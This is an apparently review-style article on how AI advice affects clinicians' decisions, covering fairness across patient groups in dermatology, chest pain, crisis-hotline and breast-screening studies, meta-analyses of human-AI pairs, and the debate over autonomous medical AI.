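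*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) found no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the 20 products it covered, all approved in Japan. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (2026) reviewed nine studies of breast cancer pathology reports. One study fully met the TRIPOD+AI item on fairness, and six did not address it. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026) notes that researchers rarely report false-negative rates by group, although these would show whether disease is missed more often in some groups than in others.

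Reporting results by group won't help much if the groups are too small. Walston and colleagues estimate that a tuberculosis study needs about 1,400 patients of each sex to measure sensitivity in each with reasonable precision, if a tenth of the patients have the disease. One study with that rate of disease had 1,232 patients in total. Reviewers could combine small studies, but only if each one gives the size of its groups. Of the 67 studies that reported performance by age, 27 did not give the size of their age groups.

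## What the studies find about patient groups

AI advice can help one group of patients more than another even when the AI is equally accurate for both. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians.

### Light and dark skin

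The physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. If a neural network's diagnosis was not on the list, the physician saw it and could put it first, add it to the list or ignore it. About a third of the 364 photographs showed dark skin. On the eight diseases the researchers focused on, the network was right for 58% of the photographs of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin.

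| | First-choice diagnosis right, unaided | First-choice diagnosis right, with AI | Any listed diagnosis right, unaided | Any listed diagnosis right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% | 37% | 60% |
| Primary care physicians | 13% | 22% | 17% | 47% |

The figures in the last column are based on four diagnoses instead of three, but the extra diagnosis explains little of the gain. When the suggestion replaced the third diagnosis, the figures were still 59% and 46%.

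Unaided, both professions were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. With the AI, the gap in first-choice accuracy widened for primary care physicians from about 3 percentage points to 8. They still improved on dark skin, where the published estimates imply a gain of 3 to 6 points, compared with 8 to 11 on light skin.

Groh and colleagues found no significant evidence that the gap widened for dermatologists. The contrast between the professions is uncertain, because on first-choice diagnoses it could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23). It was statistically significant only when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list counted (P = 0.03).

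Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompts primary care physicians to consider diseases that they do not know how to rule out on dark skin. That could explain why some physicians put a wrong suggestion first. It does not explain why the gap also widened by five points when a correct diagnosis counted anywhere on the physician's list, since adding a wrong suggestion cannot lower that score. The physicians probably also rejected more correct suggestions on dark skin, which would be under-reliance. Calculating RAIR for each skin tone would test this.

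Familiarity with dark skin seems to affect accuracy. Before receiving any advice, primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. First-choice accuracy with AI was also lower when the button for putting the AI's suggestion first was at the bottom of the screen instead of the top, by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 points among primary care physicians.

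The physicians had one photograph per patient and no medical history, so they were less accurate than they would be in a clinic. Dermatologists were less likely to say they would order a biopsy for a dangerous skin lymphoma when the patient had dark skin. The physicians made their biopsy decisions before they saw the AI's suggestion, so the experiment cannot show whether the suggestion would have changed them.

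The network is now several years old, and a newer system may not itself be equally accurate across skin tones. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025), a dermatologist assessed the output of SkinGPT-4, a language model that also reads images, and found a difference of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin, on a scale from 0 to 1. No other clinician used the advice in that evaluation.

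### The same chest pain in two patients

A physician might also treat identical advice differently depending on who the patient is. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their chest pain preprint, tested this with 50 US physicians. Each watched a video of an actor describing tiredness and shortness of breath after a walk. The script was the same, but half of the physicians saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. The physicians did not know that the researchers were studying bias.

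The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after advice from GPT-4. They all read the same prepared text for the first two questions, and could ask GPT-4 anything for the last two. The patient needed to go to an emergency department, but only 12% of physicians chose that at first, and 26% would have asked the patient to come back in a week.

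| | Before advice | After advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man (25 physicians) | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
| Black woman (25 physicians) | 63% | 80% | 18 points |

The gains were nearly identical between patient groups, and the interaction was not statistically significant (P = 0.88). Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved decisions "without introducing or exacerbating" bias.

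That conclusion is too strong for a trial of this size. If we assume that the physicians' individual gains had a standard deviation of 0.8 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups would extend about 11 points in each direction. The data would then be compatible with a gain of 12 points for one patient and 23 for the other. The gains were also less equal in relative terms, as the advice removed about a third of the errors for the white man and nearly half for the Black woman.

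Before advice, physicians did better for the Black woman, whereas in an earlier study with the same videos they did worse for her. Goh and colleagues suggest that their physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching. Since the Black patient was at no disadvantage before the advice, the trial could not show whether advice reduces or worsens an existing disadvantage. The trial also changed race and sex together, so an effect of one could have cancelled out an effect of the other.

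GPT-4 suggested the same answers whatever race or sex the researchers mentioned in the prompt. The trial therefore did not test how physicians respond to advice that varies with a patient's race or sex. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, cites the trial but still describes AI's role in reducing physicians' bias as uncertain.

### Biased advice in a mental health emergency

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested deliberately biased AI advice. They asked 438 clinicians to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. The clinicians could send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described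 the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group of clinicians had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, in either an unbiased version or a biased one that recommended calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short sentences was enough to make the model biased. Some clinicians read an instruction, such as a message saying the model thought they should call for police help. Others either read a description saying the model had flagged the call for risk of violence or saw no flag.

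The first two columns of figures show the odds of calling the police for one kind of patient relative to another, so 1 means equal treatment. The last shows how much a recommendation or flag raised those odds. (Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.)

| AI advice | African-American compared with white | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | Effect of the AI's recommendation or flag |
|---|---|---|---|
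| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
| Unbiased description | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Biased description | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

An odds ratio of 1.54 means that if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, they would do so for about 40% of African-American men. The 103 people without clinical training who saw the biased instructions responded in much the same way as the clinicians, so training gave little protection against the bias.

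Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptions let clinicians keep their original, unbiased judgement. Comparing the two wordings directly gives mixed support for this conclusion. For race, the odds ratio under biased instructions was 1.4 times the one under biased descriptions (approximate confidence interval 0.8 to 2.4), so chance could explain the difference. For religion, it was 1.9 times as large (1.1 to 3.3), which is better evidence that the wording mattered.

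A possible explanation is in the last column, where biased flags had no detectable effect on whether clinicians called the police. Clinicians seem to have disregarded the biased model's flags in general, rather than picking out the biased ones and following the rest. Adam and colleagues suggest that this model recommended calling the police so often that its flags looked unreasonable. Flags from the unbiased model did influence clinicians, though apparently less than its instructions did. Rewording an instruction as a description may therefore protect patients from bad advice partly by weakening all advice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how good the advice usually is, which this experiment could not measure because it had no correct answers.

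The summaries also stated the man's race and religion outright, which may have made clinicians more careful to avoid bias. The group without AI might have shown more bias if a name or a voice had suggested these details instead. In the pneumonia trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians likewise became less accurate when they saw scores from a deliberately biased model.

### Language models tested without clinicians

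Much of the recent work on bias in language models tests the models without clinicians. Researchers give a model the same case many times, change only the patient's race or sex, and compare the answers. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) did this with 705 dental X-rays, three commercial models and 12 versions of the prompt. The resulting 25,380 recommendations changed with the patient's description. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found stable biases that differed from model to model. A model stated the patient's sex less often when allowed to decline, but its diagnoses still differed.

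A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) therefore compares the differences between patient groups with the differences between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt, because random variation could otherwise be mistaken for discrimination.

These audits can show that advice is unequal, but not how unequal the resulting care would be. Suppose that a model recommends a strong painkiller for 60% of white patients and 50% of Black patients with the same injury. If clinicians copied the model in half of all cases and decided equally for both groups in the rest, the gap in prescriptions would be five points instead of ten. Clinicians who noticed the pattern could shrink it further, and clinicians who shared the bias could make it larger than the model's. (The numbers are invented.)

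The chest pain trial is one of the few studies that gave physicians a language model's advice and compared the results by patient group. Research on mental health care has also advanced little beyond the GPT-2 experiment. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, from October 2025, notes that little research has examined how generative AI can support clinical decisions in that field.

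### Breast screening by race and ethnicity

Patient studies can be large enough to compare groups with more confidence. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison by race, the ASSURE study of 579,583 mammograms at 109 US sites. In the US, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. During the AI period, software from DeepHealth marked suspicious areas for that radiologist. If the radiologist cleared a woman whose mammogram the software rated as suspicious, a breast imaging specialist reviewed it. This happened for 8% of mammograms.

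The researchers compared the last five months of 2022 with a period before the software was introduced. Cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 mammograms, and the share of women who had to return for further tests rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. The last column below is calculated from the published differences.

| | Relative increase in cancers found | Extra cancers found per 1,000 | Extra recalls per 1,000 | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
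|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 21.8% | 1.23 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Black women | 20.4% | 0.91 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Hispanic women | 21.8% | 0.73 | 9.9 | 14 |
| All women | 21.6% | 0.99 | 6.0 | 6 |

The relative increases were almost the same. They were also similar for women with dense breasts (22.7%), whose cancers are harder to see, and other women (21.0%). Louis and colleagues describe the benefits as equitable. They attribute the smaller absolute gains for Black and Hispanic women to lower rates of breast cancer in these groups.

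The recall results are less reassuring. Among Hispanic women, about 14 more had to return for tests for each extra cancer found, compared with four among white women. Each recall means worry and often a day off work. These ratios are imprecise, and the effect of AI did not differ significantly between racial and ethnic groups after adjustment for age, breast density and radiologist. But the extra recalls deserve as much attention as the extra cancers found when a programme claims to benefit all groups equally.

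Differences between groups remain very uncertain even with half a million mammograms. The increase in cancers found per 1,000 was 0.32 larger for White women than for Black women. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the number of mammograms, runs from 0.7 smaller to 1.4 larger, so the true difference could be as large as the overall benefit.

ASSURE was also not randomised, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected detection. Seven of its nine authors worked for DeepHealth. The study counted the cancers that screening found, not those it missed, and it did not follow women to see whether they lived longer. In the US, Black women are less likely than white women to get breast cancer but more likely to die of it, partly because of delays in diagnosis and follow-up, which software does not remove by finding more cancers.

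A randomised trial that measures missed cancers would need to be far bigger than MASAI to compare patient groups. The interval cancer rates in MASAI correspond to about 82 women with AI-supported reading and 93 with standard reading. In a group that made up a tenth of the participants, the numbers would be about eight and nine, too few for any analysis to show whether AI had helped that group.

A small patient group can leave it unclear whether AI works as well as a human reader for that group, even when the AI appears to do well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) used British data to compare the software alone with the first human reader. For women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, the software's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, but the confidence interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points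 higher. For women of mixed ethnicity, it was 5 points lower, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference. Both groups included few women with cancer. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant difference by age, race or breast density, but its entire sample was 202 patients.

### Patient groups in the Kenyan trial

Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of AI Consult varied with the patient's sex or age, or with the time of the visit. But the trial had only 196 treatment failures, so they had little chance of finding such variation. Judging from the uncertainty of the overall result, they could have missed an odds ratio for women that was half or double the one for men.

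Some groups were too small for any comparison. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients were over 55, and at the trial's average failure rate, about three of them would have had a treatment failure. At the same rate, about ten of the 491 infants under one year would have had one.

The trial also excluded people whom researchers could not contact afterwards, those unable to consent because of impaired mental capacity, and those who needed emergency care. The researchers collected outcomes by phone, so the first exclusion was hard to avoid, but it probably removed some of the poorest patients. The published table of patient characteristics lists age, sex, diagnosis and clinic, but not income or language. The trial therefore cannot show whether poorer patients benefited as much as others at the same clinic.

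### Whether AI makes up for a lack of specialists

Many patients have no specialist nearby. If AI advice helped generalists and junior clinicians most, it could make care more equal between well-resourced and poorly resourced places.

Some evidence suggests that less expert clinicians gain more from AI. In the lung pathology trial, junior pathologists gained nearly three times as much as senior ones. In the skin experiment, AI raised the share of cases in which any listed diagnosis was right by 30 percentage points for primary care physicians and 23 for dermatologists. On first-choice diagnoses, however, both groups gained nine points, so the primary care physicians' gain was larger only in relative terms. In radiology, clinicians who were less accurate unaided did not consistently benefit more from AI.

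A larger gain from AI also does not by itself make a generalist as accurate as a specialist. Primary care physicians using the real neural network got 22% of first-choice diagnoses right, compared with 27% for unaided dermatologists. Groh and colleagues gave other participants a simulated network, made by correcting most of the real network's errors, that was right 84% of the time. Primary care physicians who used it outperformed unaided dermatologists by four percentage points. Whether AI can stand in for a specialist therefore depends on its accuracy, and today's systems may be closer to the simulated one. But patients with dark skin who can see only a generalist are in the group that the real network helped least.

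The Penda trial in Kenya is a more direct test because its clinicians were clinical officers, who are not physicians. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. AI Consult improved the officers' notes and plans, but the trial could not establish that it improved patients' health.

Penda is also a private network of urban clinics. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with fewer resources might gain more. That is plausible, but such clinics are also less likely to have the computers, internet connection and training that the tool requires. Most language models have also learned mainly from text about richer health systems, so they may recommend tests and drugs that a rural clinic does not have. A trial in rural public clinics would show which of these effects is larger.

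AI can also improve access without making anyone's judgement more accurate. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) describes a programme at an urban safety-net facility in the US, which serves patients with little access to other care. Software called Mirai estimated each woman's risk of cancer from her mammogram while she was still there. Women in the top 10% of risk could have a radiologist read their images immediately and have any further tests they needed the same day. For someone who cannot easily take another day off work or arrange transport, that may matter more than a small gain in accuracy. The programme would do less for women who never come for screening.

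### Groups and outcomes with little evidence

Most of the evidence on assisted decisions concerns race, sex and skin tone. None of the three experiments with clinicians on skin disease, chest pain and mental health emergencies varied the patient's income, disability or language. Language may be particularly important for written advice, because a clinician who works through an interpreter may give the model a shorter and less accurate history. There is also little evidence on rural patients or on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, such as older patients with dark skin who live far from a dermatologist.

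The outcomes were also narrow, since the three experiments measured diagnoses or choices about fictitious patients, and ASSURE measured cancer detection and recalls. None of them followed patients to see whether the equal or unequal effects on decisions carried over to health, and none reported RAIR and RSR for each patient group. Groh and colleagues could probably calculate both from the 14,261 sets of diagnoses they collected, because they recorded each physician's answers before and after the AI's suggestion.

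## What reviews that pool the studies find

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can reveal an effect that each study was too small to detect. Because studies score decisions differently, reviewers often convert the results to a common scale first. One such scale is Hedges' g, which (apart from a correction for small samples) is:

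g = (average score with AI − average score without AI) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

An average across studies can mislead if the studies were designed to answer different questions, and the choice of comparator can even reverse the sign of the average. Suppose AI advice raises clinicians' accuracy from 70% to 80% in one study, where the AI alone scores 90%, and from 80% to 85% in another, where the AI alone scores 75%. Assisted clinicians score an average of 7.5 points higher than unaided ones. But compared with either unaided clinicians or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate, they score 10 points lower in the first study and 5 points higher in the second, an average loss of 2.5 points. Similarly, an average over different tasks, such as reading X-rays and planning treatment, or over different models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, may not hold for any of them.

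### Human-AI pairs and the better of the two alone

The usual benchmark is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as clinicians usually do.

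On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Some experiments did find complementarity, meaning that people with AI did better than both people alone and AI alone. Chance explains very little of the variation in results between experiments.

People working with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the same kind of AI advice, right 73% of the time, raised people's accuracy from 81% to 90% at identifying birds and from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews, which was still below the AI's accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test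 this.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the human-AI pairs because it measures them against the higher of two uncertain scores, which tends to be the luckier one. If a person and an AI are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, the higher score will be about 0.06 standard deviations too high on average. This could explain a small part of the pairs' shortfall.

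Few of those systems were language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with an almost entirely new set of experiments:

| Human-AI pairs compared with | 2024 review (mostly older AI) | 2026 review (generative AI) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

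(Figures are Hedges' g with 95% confidence intervals.)

The pattern has held as the technology changed, but the second row of the 2026 column comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments in the review. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. AI agents also did nearly all of the reviewing. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. A second AI model found no wrong numbers in the results extracted from another 30 papers, but it could miss the same kinds of errors as the first. Both averages cover many fields, so neither is an estimate for clinicians.

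### What the clinical meta-analyses add

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, compared clinicians working with and without language models. Their search, which ran to June 2025, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies, and they could pool two or three for each outcome:

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of working with a language model | 95% confidence interval |
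|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as likely | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined score for diagnosis or management | 2 | 4.9 points higher | 0.7 to 9.1 points higher |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.2 shorter to 5.0 longer |

The first result is compatible with almost anything. The second looks firmer, but it almost certainly comes from the two GPT-4 trials by Goh and colleagues, which found gains of 2 points for diagnosis and 6.5 for management. A standard random-effects calculation weights each trial like this:

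Weight = 1 ÷ (variance of the trial's own estimate + variance between trials)

For those two trials, it gives 36% of the weight to the diagnosis trial and 64% to the management trial, which makes the average 4.9 points. The intervals match the published ones almost exactly. The pooled figure therefore adds nothing for readers who know the two trials, and it averages two different tasks.

The result's statistical significance also depends on the method. The cautious method used in the 2026 review of mental workload would widen the confidence interval to between 22 points lower and 32 points higher. Wang and colleagues' own prediction interval runs from 32 points lower to 41 points higher. In their review, language models also improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%.

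A later meta-analysis with far more data, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025), pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a small gain in accuracy (g = 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). The updated version covers 42 studies published up to June 2026 and found a gain of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). If physicians' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about four points.

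Nearly tripling the number of studies hardly changed the average. The update presumably still includes the older studies, so its average mixes models of different ages and can't show whether better models have helped physicians more. The narrow interval applies only to the average. The benefit varied considerably between specialties and models, so a particular hospital could see a much larger gain or none.

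The clinical gain of 0.22 is less than half of the 0.53 for generative AI across all fields, but this does not prove that doctors benefit less than other people, because Hedges' g depends on how many cases each person judges. Suppose that advice raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. If each physician judges one case, every score is 0% or 100%, the standard deviation is about 46 points and g is 0.11. If equally skilled physicians judge 20 cases each, their average scores have a standard deviation of only about 10 points, and g is 0.49, even though patient care improves by the same amount.

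Pooling more studies doesn't remove a bias they share. Yesil Science notes that most studies in the updated meta-analysis were preprints or took place in simulated settings.

### What researchers measure, and what they leave out

A scoping review maps a field without pooling its results. Strong and colleagues classified the findings of 121 of their 140 studies (86%) as positive, but warn against reading this as a measure of effectiveness. The tally gives the same weight to large and tiny gains, and a study could count as positive because clinicians liked the tool. Strong and colleagues also advise against averaging across tasks, since studies of note drafting and tumour detection measure different things.

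The review shows that researchers seldom measure how the AI's advice affects patients. The four studies of treatment decisions that measured clinical outcomes looked at asthma attacks, deaths from sepsis, deaths after a heart procedure, and blood loss and complications in surgery. These outcomes are too different to average usefully. Of 57 studies that measured trust, 41 asked clinicians about it and 17 observed their behaviour. Only six checked whether trust matched the AI's actual performance, which is what matters for over-reliance. Few studies mentioned loss of skill, and none evaluated it systematically over time.

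In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of why AI advice helps clinicians in some cases but not others. They examined clinicians' attitudes, acceptance of recommendations and performance, but not patients' health. Experienced clinicians seemed to gain less from the advice, though this finding was inconsistent.

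Jackson and colleagues also found that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Explanations made no significant difference to performance in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 meta-analysis. These findings are compatible, because if explanations make people follow all advice more readily, performance will rise when the AI is usually right and fall when it is often wrong.

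Research on language models in medicine is growing fast, but little of it can fill these gaps. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Hawaii Medical Journal's *Large Language Model Evidence Gaps in Clinical Medicine* reports that 22.7% of them used real patient data and that 19, about one in 240, were prospective randomised trials.

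### The case for letting AI work alone

If assisted clinicians often do worse than the AI alone, a hospital might do better to remove the clinician from the decision. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made this case in JAMA in August 2026, in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They limit it to cognitive work, which leaves out surgery and other physical procedures, and argue as follows:

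1. Generative AI already matches or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while reliance on it erodes physicians' skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people working with AI.
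4. Physicians who step in to correct the AI are therefore likely to make its decisions worse.

They forecast that AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians working with or without it, and that it could be ready for some workflows, perhaps many, by 2030. They call this "unsettling" but probable, as epocrates reports.

Two of the four have a financial interest in that forecast. According to Medical Economics, Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. If so, that is a reason to check all such essays closely, including this one.

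### Testing the four premises

The third premise has the best support from pooled data. In the 2024 meta-analysis, pairs did clearly worse on average than an AI that outperformed people. Recent clinical trials often show the same pattern. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases unaided and 57.5% with AI, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The premise does have exceptions. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which full complementarity was uncommon but did occur.

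Whether correction makes the AI worse, as the fourth premise holds, depends on how often clinicians rescue a wrong answer and how often they spoil a right one. The physicians who used CORA ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions where it was wrong (34%), but ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). At those rates, physicians would improve an AI that is right less than about 76% of the time and worsen a more accurate one:

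Break-even accuracy = share of wrong answers rescued ÷ (share of wrong answers rescued + share of right answers spoiled) = 0.337 ÷ (0.337 + 0.104) = 0.76

If CORA had been right 93% of the time, as it was with GPT-5 on the larger set of questions, physicians with the same habits would have been about seven percentage points less accurate than CORA, instead of five. This supports Emanuel and his co-authors, because a better AI leaves physicians fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly change. However, the calculation assumes that physicians' habits stay the same, and it counts every error equally. A physician who stops one fatal overdose and wrongly changes two minor recommendations lowers the accuracy score but may do more good than harm.

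The comparison also leaves out other ways to divide the work. In most of the pooled experiments, a person and an AI both made the whole decision. In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs did better when they split the task into parts, though this was one of many exploratory comparisons. MASAI used such a split, with AI determining how many radiologists would read each mammogram. For chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues proposed sending each case either to a clinician or to the AI.

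The second premise combines a strong claim, that AI systems are improving quickly, with a much weaker one, that using them erodes physicians' skills. The main clinical example of such erosion is still the before-and-after comparison of colonoscopies in Poland. A wider skill gap between AI and physicians also would not mean that assisted physicians get worse in absolute terms, because people gain more from an AI that is better than they are.

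The first premise matters most, and the pooled studies support only part of it. They mostly concern diagnosis, and none of the clinical averages covers gathering information from patients or managing a chronic disease over years. Most comparisons of physicians with AI also use simulated vignettes, as *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes in its supplement, so they do not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care. The *JAMA* article itself contains some of the counter-evidence. Medical Economics lists studies in which physicians matched or outperformed AI, including on cases with atypical features, and tests in which language models behaved unpredictably.

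A reader commenting on Prasad's post argues that vignettes favour AI working alone because someone has already established the facts. In a clinic, the physician usually does that. If a patient's record wrongly lists a disease, an AI working alone may reason well from a false premise, while a physician could ask the patient. The reader cites an older study in which models did much worse on 2,400 real cases when they had to gather the information themselves.

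Newer systems have narrowed this gap. In a 2026 *Nature* study, an AI agent called Mira worked from the electronic records of more than 500 emergency department cases and was right in 87.1% of them, compared with 78.1% for a panel of physicians reviewing the same cases, NDTV reports. Working from these records is harder than working from a tidy vignette, but clinicians had already examined the patients and written the records. The physicians on the panel, like Mira, could not examine the patients.

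In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji bases his caution about the JAMA argument on medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement, which measures patients' outcomes separately from the process of care. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult found a clear improvement only in process. But it had no AI-only group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the clinical officers.

### The medical association's reply

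The American Medical Association (AMA) defends the physician's role on other grounds. Before the JAMA article appeared, the AMA had said in a press release that AI can augment physicians but should not be called a doctor. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes an interview in which the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, answered the article. The association argues that individual tasks will change, but physicians will remain responsible for human connection, clinical judgement and the proper use of technology. It also argues that performing a diagnostic task is not the same as practising medicine, and that patients do not want a language model to treat them in an emergency.

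The AMA has an interest too, because it represents physicians, whose income and authority depend on the answer.

The pooled findings do not refute the AMA's first two points, largely because the studies did not test them. Accuracy scores do not measure whether a frightened patient felt heard or agreed to treatment. But the two points do not establish that a physician should approve every diagnosis. A doctor could explain a diagnosis, discuss what the patient wants and take responsibility for the treatment even if an AI had made the diagnosis alone. If the AMA means that clinical judgement makes the AI's diagnoses more accurate, the pooled evidence is against it wherever the AI is clearly better than the physician.

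Whyte's example of a patient with chest pain in an emergency department is not a fair test of the JAMA argument, because such a patient needs physical care as well as a diagnosis. Patients' wishes matter, but they may change as people get used to AI. None of the meta-analyses measured these wishes.

Current rules make the dispute hard to settle. According to epocrates, payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and liability rules and regulations are based on human supervision. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that these barriers limit tests of AI alone in live clinics. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept a wider role for AI delays decisions about how to use and pay for it. But those decisions depend partly on evidence from patients that researchers cannot easily collect until the rules change.
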